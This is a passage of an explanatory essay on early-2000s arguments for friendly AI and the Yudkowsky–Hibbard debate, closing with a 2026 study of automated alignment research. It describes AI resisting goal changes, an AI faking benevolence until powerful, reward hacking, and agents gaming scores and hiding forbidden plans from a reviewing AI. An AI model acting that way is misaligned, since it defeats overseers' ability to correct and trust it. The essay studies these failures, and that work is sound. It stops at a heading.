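# Early arguments that developers of general AI should share a concern for friendly AI

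## What did "friendly AI" mean around 2000, and who was building general AI?

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, gave the name "friendly AI" to an artificial intelligence whose own goals lead it to benefit humans, even after it has made itself far more intelligent than they are. He worked on the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Institute hoped to build a friendly AI itself one day. It also held that nobody should build a general AI without working on friendliness, so it had to persuade the few other people already trying to build one to work on friendliness too.

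### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most domains as a human can, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. The term was not yet common in 2000, so people wrote "true AI" or "real AI". Nobody claimed to have built it. In a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Institute classed every AI that existed then as a tool, unable to make independent decisions that could harm or benefit anyone.

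A seed AI is an AI designed to understand its own design and improve it. A version that is slightly better at programming writes a successor that is better still, and this repeats until humans have nothing left to contribute. If that happens too fast for people to correct mistakes, it is called a hard takeoff. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length paper that first stated the Institute's case in full, describes a hard takeoff as reaching superintelligence within weeks or hours. A slow takeoff would need months or years just to get clearly past the human level.

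Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course, and he also argued that planning for one was sound engineering. Someone cautiously estimating a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected drivers will turn up, while someone cautiously designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. AI forecasters were cautious in the way the revenue estimator is. They assumed that progress would be slow, that machines would have to cooperate with humans to survive, and that someone could always switch them off. A designer of friendly AI had to assume the opposite on each count, and also that the first version must have no unrecoverable errors. Yudkowsky admitted that assumptions can be so conservative that they make the problem impossible.

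As for friendliness itself, Yudkowsky defined it by behaviour. Friendly AI meant the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and in everything more advanced than that. He left the internal mechanism open but ruled out two kinds of solution. A designer could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence, or on its believing something false, because self-improvement would undo both. (The term has since fallen out of use. Researchers have preferred "AI alignment" since around 2015, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry *friendly artificial intelligence*.)

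### A goal of the AI's own

In 2000, most people who had thought about safe robots had got their ideas from Isaac Asimov. Every robot in his stories has Three Laws, the first of which forbids it to injure a human being. Yudkowsky acknowledged the instinctive appeal of a flat ban on killing, because something might exploit any exception. But he doubted that the ban even described friendly behaviour, and asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has explicitly asked for it.

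His larger complaint was that such laws assume a robot has an innate nature that orders must restrain. In the stories, the plot begins when those orders fail. Evolution gave humans an innate nature that includes resentment and a taste for power, but software has whatever nature its programmers build. The Institute's *What is Friendly AI?* compares piling up coercions against a rebellious streak that nobody has programmed to charging at full speed at a door that turns out to be ajar. Expecting kindness to appear by itself is the opposite mistake, because nobody has programmed that either. Programmers therefore had to build a mind that wants to be friendly, and if it ever stopped wanting to, they had already lost.

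That does not mean an AI would never resist its makers, and the article works through a case in which it does. Take an AI in a car factory whose supergoal, the thing it values for its own sake, is to paint cars green. The factory switches to red. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, its future self will paint cars red, which means fewer green cars. Judged by the goal it has now, that is a bad outcome, so it tries to prevent the change. No resentment comes into it. The resistance follows from the goal being absolute, and the same absoluteness would make the AI resist a later attempt to install a more flexible goal system. (An AI at an infantile stage would not get far with its resistance. A mature one might.)

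The proposed remedy was to make the goals probabilistic. The article illustrates this with a programmer who types that the sky is blue. A tool would just store the statement, but a mind would treat it as evidence, reasoning that the programmer probably knows what colour the sky is, so the sky is probably blue. When the programmer adds the next day that the sky is purple at night, the AI revises its belief, because it understands that the programmer's word was its only ground for that belief. Yudkowsky wanted goals to work the same way. The AI would hold its supergoals as hypotheses about what is right, know that fallible humans had supplied them, and accept corrections as better information. The Institute thought this would take little work compared with building a working goal system at all, but that someone had to do it deliberately.

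Yudkowsky divided the field into three problems. *Content* is the problem of getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is the problem of building an AI that can learn what friendliness is, and *structure* is the problem of building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. For content, his working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI should cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He expected to get some of this wrong, so he emphasized a structure that could recover from programmers' errors.

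Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) stated the objection to short lists of laws more formally in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He modeled what humans care about as a utility function U(x) with additive components U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. In his example, a programmer sloppily transfers ten of them into a machine as V₁ to V₁₀, so the machine and the humans will sometimes disagree even about these ten. The machine gives no weight to the other components, so it might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, but he thought the actual proposals were worse than his model, because their inventors wanted to give a machine ten moral statements without the emotions that let a human listener interpret them sensibly.

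The 2001 design kept some safeguards, including ethical injunctions that the programmers would add long before the AI needed them and a "controlled ascent", in which the AI delays a hard takeoff while its programmers catch up. But a controlled ascent still depends on the AI being willing to wait when asked.

### The people

An October 2000 exchange on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, shows how few people were thinking about friendly AI. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Institute, listed the people who were dealing with the question: Yudkowsky; Ben Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky was "working" on; and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI as an academic field. Minsky had recently heard Yudkowsky's talk on friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

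Yudkowsky (2000), in a reply headed *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported that Minsky had got no further than remarking that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem in number theory, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. The talk had no visible effect on Minsky, who did not seem to want to discuss the matter with anyone, and Yudkowsky had "written him off" unless something new came up. This is one side's account of a brief encounter, and Yudkowsky was then twenty-one, with no formal education in AI. He used nearly the same example himself in *Creating Friendly AI* the following June, replacing Goldbach's conjecture with the Riemann Hypothesis. He classed it as a "subgoal stomp", a failure in which pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. His objection was that Minsky had stopped at what Yudkowsky considered the first step.

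Goertzel was a more promising case. He was chief technology officer of Webmind, a start-up trying to build a thinking machine, and after it failed in 2001 he continued with a successor project, Novamente. By October 2000 he had read Yudkowsky's technical paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The two had exchanged comments on friendliness, and each was waiting for the other's documents before going into more detail. Yudkowsky thought Goertzel expected a friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly and stay within the human economy. He hoped either to change Goertzel's mind about the speed or to persuade him to design for the faster case anyway. When *Creating Friendly AI* came out, Goertzel had objections, but its first page carried praise from him and from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute.

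Three other people recur in the debate. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, started his own general-AI company, Adaptive A.I., in 2001. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind, then did a doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He doubted that Yudkowsky's order of work could succeed. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed that AI needed to be made safe but rejected the Institute's approach. In *SIAI critique* he objected that an analysis of safe AI needs a sufficient model of intelligence, which he thought the Institute lacked. His own proposal, first published in 2001, was an AI that learns to recognise and value long-term life satisfaction in humans. He later withdrew it because, as he explained in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, such an AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy.

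These people argued mostly on two mailing lists. Yudkowsky ran SL4, short for "shock level four", the top level of a scale he had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are. Goertzel ran the AGI list. Hibbard sent his critique to both.

University AI research was a long way from general AI. In *What is Friendly AI?*, the Institute acknowledged that, according to the scientific consensus, no existing project had the potential to grow into a true AI, and that its own belief in true AI within ten years was not conservative. It knew of only one project advanced enough to take even the first steps towards friendliness, which it did not name, but said there might be a dozen tomorrow. Outsiders remarked on how small the Institute was. In *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the 2004 paper, Hibbard predicted that the United States government would take over a true AI developed by a group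 as small as the Institute. Legg, commenting in 2008 under Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, called it one small group out of many around the world doing AI research.

### The documents

Yudkowsky recalled in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that at sixteen he had made a philosophical mistake about morality, which led him to think any sufficiently powerful self-improving system would turn out friendly on its own. He did not acknowledge that there was a problem until he was twenty. In a later autobiographical essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he dated his full-time technical work on AI morality to 2000.

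In September of that year Yudkowsky set out to write what he expected to be a small section on friendliness for *Coding a Transhuman AI*. On 18 April 2001 he released a draft for comment, announcing in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the section was now more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. In May he made it a separate work. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001, along with the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, a short list of design recommendations for other developers. The draft had circulated among futurists first. The Institute published all this on its own website and invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities".

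*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, dated May 2004, replaced the earlier account of what a friendly AI should aim at with, roughly, whatever humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes agreed. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters, one of them on AI, for an academic volume on global catastrophic risks that appeared in 2008.

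By then Yudkowsky had disowned the 2001 design, though mostly in general terms. In the 2004 paper he wrote that he had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close", and that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it. Later, on his homepage, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The evidence that he disowned *Creating Friendly AI* in particular is second-hand. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong thread from about a decade after its publication, one commenter agrees with Yudkowsky's insistence that the document is obsolete, but adds that a few people at the Institute still found points in it that nobody had made elsewhere.

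The surviving PDF, reissued under the MIRI name, has different chapter numbers from the 2001 versions. The policy chapter, which is the most relevant to what the Institute wanted from other developers, is chapter 6 in the PDF. It was section 4.4 in the April 2001 draft, and citations from the period to part 4 of the web text refer to the same chapter.

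## Why was building capability without a friendliness programme judged dangerous?

Yudkowsky expected that building general AI with no programme for making it friendly, or leaving that for later, would end in extinction. *Creating Friendly AI* classed most forms of unfriendly AI as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "Bangs", disasters that wipe out Earth's intelligent life fairly suddenly. Bostrom listed eleven Bangs in order of probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth.

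The argument rests on three premises and a conclusion. The Institute's writers made these claims in different places over about ten years and never set them out as a proof, but together they run like this:

1. An AI has only the goals that its design gives it.
2. Benevolence is a complicated thing to design, so it will not appear unless someone works on it.
3. A hard takeoff leaves no time to repair a mistake.
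4. Therefore the work on friendliness has to be done before anyone succeeds in building general AI.

### Goals, values and time

The first premise was that an AI neither hates people nor cares about them unless it is designed to. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that indifference would be dangerous enough, because people need scarce resources to stay alive and an AI may have other uses for them. A superintelligent AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found uses for that energy that served its goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive.

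Taken literally, the premise fits only a program whose goals somebody wrote in. An AI produced by a search or training process has whatever goals that process happened to favour. In the 2010 paper's example, evolutionary pressure would select AIs that prefer spending resources on reproduction to spending them on humans, although nobody specified that goal. Language models in 2026 also flatter their users and sometimes deceive them, though no developer asked for that. This correction doesn't help the case for building capability first, because the resulting AI has goals that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody knows.

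Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that the things humans value for their own sake are extremely complicated, and that people cannot see this complexity just by looking inward. Giving an AI a fixed list of today's values would not work. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery, yet most random changes to its values would have made it worse. A mistake would also last, because most goal systems would probably resist changes to themselves, as the car-painting AI did. The designer therefore has to pick out, from an enormous space of possible minds, one that prefers to be friendly.

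Programmers don't have to understand human values in full if the machine can learn them from people. The 2010 paper recommends something like this, with an AI that observes humans, asks them questions or scans their brains. So the premise is narrower than it first looks, but someone still has to make sure that the learning aims at the right target. Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about whether that is hard.

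Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that an unfriendly AI above the human level was probably a total loss for humanity, even if its makers had locked it in a basement with no internet access and one text terminal, so any work on friendliness had to happen before that point. He considered using a counter as an alarm. If a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the counter could halt it and page the programmers when it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. The program would check the counter at every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. He called this a makeshift, because it would miss an AI whose improvements were few but very good, and a more mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and object. Even if the alarm worked, the programmers would still have to do all the friendliness work they had skipped.

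Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that the speed of the takeoff was their least certain premise. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further ones, but the easy improvements run out first, and they found it hard to estimate which effect would be stronger. They gave two reasons to expect a fast rise. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. And humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could, so there is no reason to think that intelligence peaks near our level. These reasons suggest that a fast rise is possible, but not how fast it would be. Developers have since released one model after another and fixed faults in between, which a takeoff lasting hours would not have allowed. However, none of those models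 has yet designed its successors without people, as a seed AI was supposed to do.

The argument can hold even if takeoff is slow. An unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it is powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and it could no longer pursue its goals. The 2010 paper mentions this only briefly, but the point is important because programmers could have years to repair the mistake without any sign that they had made one.

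The conclusion that friendliness work must come first also assumes that people can do it in advance. Shane Legg doubted this in a comment under a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, and the Institute's own writers partly agreed with him. According to the 2010 paper, learning how to reduce the risks will become easier as advanced AI gets closer, so early research should be the kind whose benefits compound. This is a weaker requirement than solving friendliness beforehand.

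Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If so, a project that skipped friendliness would gain little speed. But his estimate came from his own theory of friendliness, which no one had tested on a working system.

### Smiley faces

Bill Hibbard thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn what people mean by happiness. In 2001 he had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. People's happiness would reinforce the machine's behaviour, and their unhappiness would discourage it.

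Yudkowsky used this proposal as his example of a technical failure in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The chapter's general theme is overconfidence. Yudkowsky (2006) began the draft by calling it by far the greatest danger of AI "that people conclude too early that they understand it". About Hibbard's machine he asked whether, if it were superintelligent, the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and in June 2006 the two argued it out on the mailing lists. (Hibbard was not the only person to have made such a proposal. The book's editors wanted named examples, Yudkowsky explained to him, and most of the others had only said such things in conversation or by email, whereas Hibbard had published his in a journal.)

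Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even a simple neural network can learn that difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would. In his example, programmers show a young AI three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later, as a superintelligence, it comes across two more human smiles and three smiley faces, among galaxies, nanofactories and more dogs. A rule that counts only the human smiles as good and a rule that also counts the smileys both fit the original lesson perfectly, and nothing in the new examples shows which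 rule the programmers had in mind. The AI can see the difference between a smiley and a face, but it may have learned a rule under which that difference doesn't matter.

Making an AI more intelligent does not obviously help, because the AI uses its intelligence to pursue the rule it has. Yudkowsky told Hibbard, "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." He referred to a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to spot cloudy days instead. A network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

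The programmers also could not count on correcting the AI later. Yudkowsky wrote that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count as smiles. Once it can fill a galaxy with them, the programmers' frowns would matter very little to it by comparison.

Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what is and isn't a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this consensus. By then he had also dropped the hard-wiring. His 2004 design had one process that kept learning what counts as human happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and another that learned how to make people happy in that sense. Yudkowsky thought the new reward had the same problem, since the AI might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

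Hibbard also replied that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a general framework covering many algorithms, most of them not yet invented. If Yudkowsky wanted to claim that it must lead to unfriendly AI, he had to show this in general, not just for one primitive network.

Yudkowsky was right that a finite set of examples fits many rules, and that intelligence does not lead an AI to the rule its teachers meant unless it already wants to find it. This is a general reason why such a system can go wrong but doesn't prove that it must, and Hibbard was entitled to point that out. In these emails Hibbard gave up only the hard-wiring, and he did so for a different reason. He thought people might be happier in other physical forms, and that the AI should still recognise them as human. The flaw he admitted later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, is closer to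 the smiley example because the AI again collects its reward in a way its designer never intended. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, meaning that a system exploits the stand-in for a goal and neglects what people wanted. It is still common enough in language models for researchers to run benchmarks on it.

### How computing power changes the odds

*Creating Friendly AI* argues that if intelligence cannot replace an understanding of friendliness, faster computers are a problem, because they make AI easier to build without making friendliness any easier to achieve. This is the most original part of its policy chapter.

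Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence a person needs to create an AI falling as computing power grows. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and that figure doubled every couple of years. With little computing power, only a genius far beyond any living person could create an AI. AI arrives when the intelligence required falls to the level of the best current AI project. People usually pictured AI arriving when computing power rose past that of a human brain.

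He named five quantities that decide what happens then:

- the intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power grows;
- the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of friendliness, which computing power does not change;
- the intelligence needed to apply such a theory once someone has invented it;
- the intelligence needed to accept that friendliness is necessary at all;
- how much differences in intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and plain luck.

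He held the second quantity constant because, once somebody knows how to build an AI, making it friendly depends on architecture, content and depth of understanding, none of which faster chips provide.

In an example with invented numbers, building an AI takes a skill level of 160 today, and this requirement falls by 4 points a year. Inventing a theory of friendliness takes 140, and the best team in the world has 150. That team can build an AI after two and a half years, when the requirement has fallen to 150. For another two and a half years, the requirement stays at 140 or above, so every team able to build an AI can also make it friendly. After year five, it drops below 140, and some teams can build an AI but not make it friendly.

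| Year | Skill needed to build AI | Teams able to build it | If friendliness takes 140 | If friendliness takes 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | None | – | – |
| 2.5 | 150 | Only the best team | It can also make the AI friendly | It cannot |
| 5 | 140 | Every team at 140 or above | All of them can, the weakest only just | None can |
| 7.5 | 130 | Every team at 130 or above | Those below 140 cannot | None can |

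Suppose the best team publishes its theory, and applying it takes a skill of only 120. Then the weaker teams of year six can also build a friendly AI, and the safe period lasts until year ten, provided those teams accept that they need the theory. If money counts for more than skill, a rich team with a skill of 135 that enters the race in year six may finish before a cleverer, poorer team that started earlier. Safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory.

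Yudkowsky advised building a friendly AI quickly. He argued that the best time was shortly after it first became feasible, when only the most capable people could do it. Waiting would not make friendliness easier, and later "any good hacker" might be able to build an AI. Someone might even create one by accident with a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful. More computing power would also make the takeoff faster.

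This is good advice with the first set of numbers, but not if friendliness requires a skill level of 155. The best team can then build an AI in year two and a half, but nobody knows how to make it friendly, so hurrying only brings the disaster forward. A more skilled team, an easier theory or a slower fall in the skill needed to build AI would help. For example, if shared research makes friendliness one point easier each year, and slower chip progress cuts the skill needed to build an AI by only 2 points a year, both requirements reach 150 in year five. The best team can then do both jobs at once, so the advice reverses and delay becomes worthwhile.

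The danger depended on whether friendliness would be harder to achieve than AI itself when AI first became possible. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought it would be easier. He reasoned that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and, he hoped, would know far more about friendliness. He wrote that the same "hopefully" held true for the moment when AI first became barely feasible, but he gave no argument for this. He also wanted to hurry because he expected public misinformation about AI to peak at the worst possible time, and because friendly AI would help people cope with nanotechnology, though it could only do so if someone knew how to make it friendly.

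He also said his reassurance about the effort Friendliness required would fail if programmers had a great surplus of computing power. They could then breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it. Friendliness would be harder to achieve, teaching it would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Today's developers let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers in their models. This isn't quite directed evolution, but it is closer to the case he feared than to the hand-designed seed AI he was planning.

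### Yudkowsky's own change of mind

Yudkowsky had once put capability first himself. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled the AI proposals he had made in 1997, when he still expected a powerful enough AI to turn out friendly on its own. He had no code ready to run, but he fully intended to write it.

By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky had noticed the problem of friendliness and written a book about it, but he still meant to press ahead with his plans hardly changed. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt, because he doesn't feel that one is allowed to happen to him. He didn't look back at his 1997 proposals and see what they would have done until late 2002, after what he called an insight into optimization. He concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him along with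 everyone else.

He then had to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code. He found this very hard, partly because of what others in the field would think. An AI researcher could say "I know how to build general AI" or "I don't know how, so I work on something narrower". But there was no respectable position for someone who intended to build a general AI, couldn't yet, and was trying to find out what was missing.

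The essay also revises Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that the best project should move quickly because the others would be worse. He now thought that this treated the problem as an exam graded on a curve, when even the most careful project in the world might not be careful enough, and then everyone would die. Looking back, he wrote, he saw that his careful arguments for continuing at full speed offered no protection. The advice to hurry in *Creating Friendly AI* is presumably one of them. In terms of the invented numbers, he now asked whether 150 was enough rather than whether the best team was ahead of its rivals.

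Builders often told him that if they slowed down to work on safety, someone who didn't care about it would get there first. He had once said the same, and he used his own case to explain their thinking. He thought losing the race felt real to them in a way that killing six billion people by their own mistake did not. This is a guess about other people's minds, which he admitted is unsafe to make. It also doesn't answer their argument, since careless rivals may exist whether or not a builder is honest about his motives. And a memory written down six years later to support an argument is weak evidence of exactly what he believed in 1997 or 2001.

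Yudkowsky's emails to Hibbard are closer to the events and consistent with the essay. In June 2006 he wrote that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, and that other people could legitimately cite it as an example of what not to do. This first-hand statement is stronger evidence that he had disowned the book than the later forum comments are. When pressed, he couldn't think offhand of a single positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics, though he thought some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held.

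### Can computing power help with friendliness after all?

The claim that computing power does nothing for friendliness can now be tested, because computing power runs AI agents that can do research, including research on how to make other AIs behave. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether language models could help to align themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment that August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

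They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. For each fault, they picked a small public model that showed it clearly. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents read each other's results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

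The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents worked on three to five tests per fault, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test at its starting value scored zero overall. This guarded against a problem Yudkowsky had raised with Hibbard, that a system can satisfy its teacher's examples by following the wrong rule. The precaution seems to have been needed, because when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

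The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults, according to Anthropic. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The humans covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

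The comparison favours the agents, as the researchers partly acknowledged. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

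Another test comes close to the situation Yudkowsky worried about, in which people must align an AI stronger than any they already trust. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, reached 72%.

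So computing power can now do some friendliness work, and the line that the 2001 argument treated as constant falls. How far it falls depends on which of Yudkowsky's quantities is meant. The agents mostly applied published ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one known technique, in which the model trains on its own unflattering answers. When the researchers took away the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran this comparison only once. People had also chosen the faults and the tests that would measure them. This is good evidence that applying a theory has become easier, but much weaker evidence that inventing one has, which is the part Yudkowsky claimed was constant.

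The agents' fixes also had side effects. Although Anthropic wrote that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, the appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that the models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because it could only detect losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. The researchers caught these partly because the agents still wrote down what they were doing, which a future model may not do.

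The limits on what such agents can work on matter more for the old argument. An agent needs a test to improve against, and there is no test for a fault that nobody has seen yet. Faults that only appear over days of independent work are slow to test for. The researchers therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the invented example, both lines would now be falling, but the one for building AI would fall faster, so people would still end up able to build AI that they cannot make safe. The help also comes late, because it depends on AI good enough to do research, and in 2001 Yudkowsky wanted the theory to be ready before anyone had such AI.

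A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to faults that people already understand well. For other faults, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research by AI agents could fail even if no AI is scheming and the problem is solvable. Much alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work on these questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then build the next system, wrongly confident that they had made it safe.

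## Why did every leading project have to share the concern?

A careful project protects people only if it finishes before a careless one, or if its AI can deal with whatever the careless one builds. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked how much time a project would save by ignoring friendliness. If programmers designed their AI by hand, he thought ignoring friendliness would save very little time, and one careful project in the lead might be enough. If they bred the AI with vast computing power, he thought a careless project would finish first, so every serious competitor would have to share the concern.

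### What friendliness costs

Yudkowsky thought friendliness might demand great depth of understanding, even compared with building the rest of an AI, but at most a tenth as many programmer-hours. If the rest of the AI takes a team ten years, friendliness adds at most one more, and a team that skips it finishes in year ten instead of year eleven. Yudkowsky expected differences in money and talent to matter far more. The atomic bomb shows how large the gaps between projects can be. In an outline for a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. An extra year's work would not have changed the order. But projects that read the same published research may be much closer together, and then a year could decide which finishes first. Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes both that friendliness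 adds little work and that the leading projects are far apart.

Some of the work would also benefit developers directly. For instance, a counter that halts an AI when it improves too fast lets programmers go on holiday without returning to an unrecognisable system.

All this fails if programmers have such a surplus of computing power that they can use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that score best and repeats the process. Yudkowsky thought friendliness would be "not too much harder" this way, but it would become the programmers' main job because the computer would do most of the other work. If the search takes one year and friendliness adds three years of human work, a careful project needs four years to finish what a careless one finishes in one, and hardly any advantage in funding or talent would make up for the delay.

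In that situation, he wrote, one could only hope that all the fairly competent projects happened to care about friendliness. He thought humanity might survive if ten first-rank projects were competing, but not if a hundred were.

### Ten projects or a hundred

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but suppose each project takes the necessary care with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and any careless project beats all the careful ones. The outcome is then good only if every project is careful. With ten projects, the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With a hundred, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. For a hundred projects to be as safe as ten, each would have to be careful with probability about 0.995.

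Now suppose that carelessness doesn't make a project faster, and that only the first AI matters. The winner is then as likely to be careful as any other project, with probability 0.95, however many projects there are. Between these extremes, a careless project might be more likely to win than a careful one without being certain to beat it.

| A careless project's chance of winning, compared with a careful one's | Chance of a careful winner, ten projects | Chance of a careful winner, a hundred projects |
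|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twice as high | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ten times as high | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Any careless project is certain to beat the careful ones | 0.60 | 0.006 |

The number of projects therefore matters a great deal only when carelessness nearly decides which project succeeds. If carelessness only doubles a project's chances, a hundred competitors are hardly more dangerous than ten. Yudkowsky's remark holds only in the extreme case, which is the case he was discussing.

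The argument also depends on projects deciding independently. If they all read the same literature, they may all accept the need for friendliness or all dismiss it. If there is a 95% chance that the whole field accepts it, the chance of a good outcome is still 95%, even with a hundred projects and even if a single defector would win. This is a reason to try to persuade the whole field as well as individual teams, though a shared opinion carries the risk that everyone adopts the same mistaken theory. Yudkowsky wrote that awareness of friendliness across the AI community becomes more important as more projects tie for the lead. He expected the teams closest to a hard takeoff to be pursuing one deliberately, and hoped that such teams would tend to know more about friendliness.

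The assumption that only the first AI matters is also a large one. Another passage of the book describes a future in which each new superintelligence rules its own community. Most are good, but new ones keep arriving until one is an aggressor that swallows up everyone without an impregnable defence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each AI is good with probability 0.95 and a single bad one is enough to cause disaster, the probability of avoiding disaster with a hundred AIs is again 0.006, even though no project has gained speed by being careless.

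He thought a friendly AI would probably deal with this by becoming a "Sysop", an operating system for the whole solar system that would stop anyone from building an aggressor, but he left that decision to the AI. The 0.95 therefore depends on the first friendly AI being able and willing to restrain all later AIs.

### How long the leader can wait

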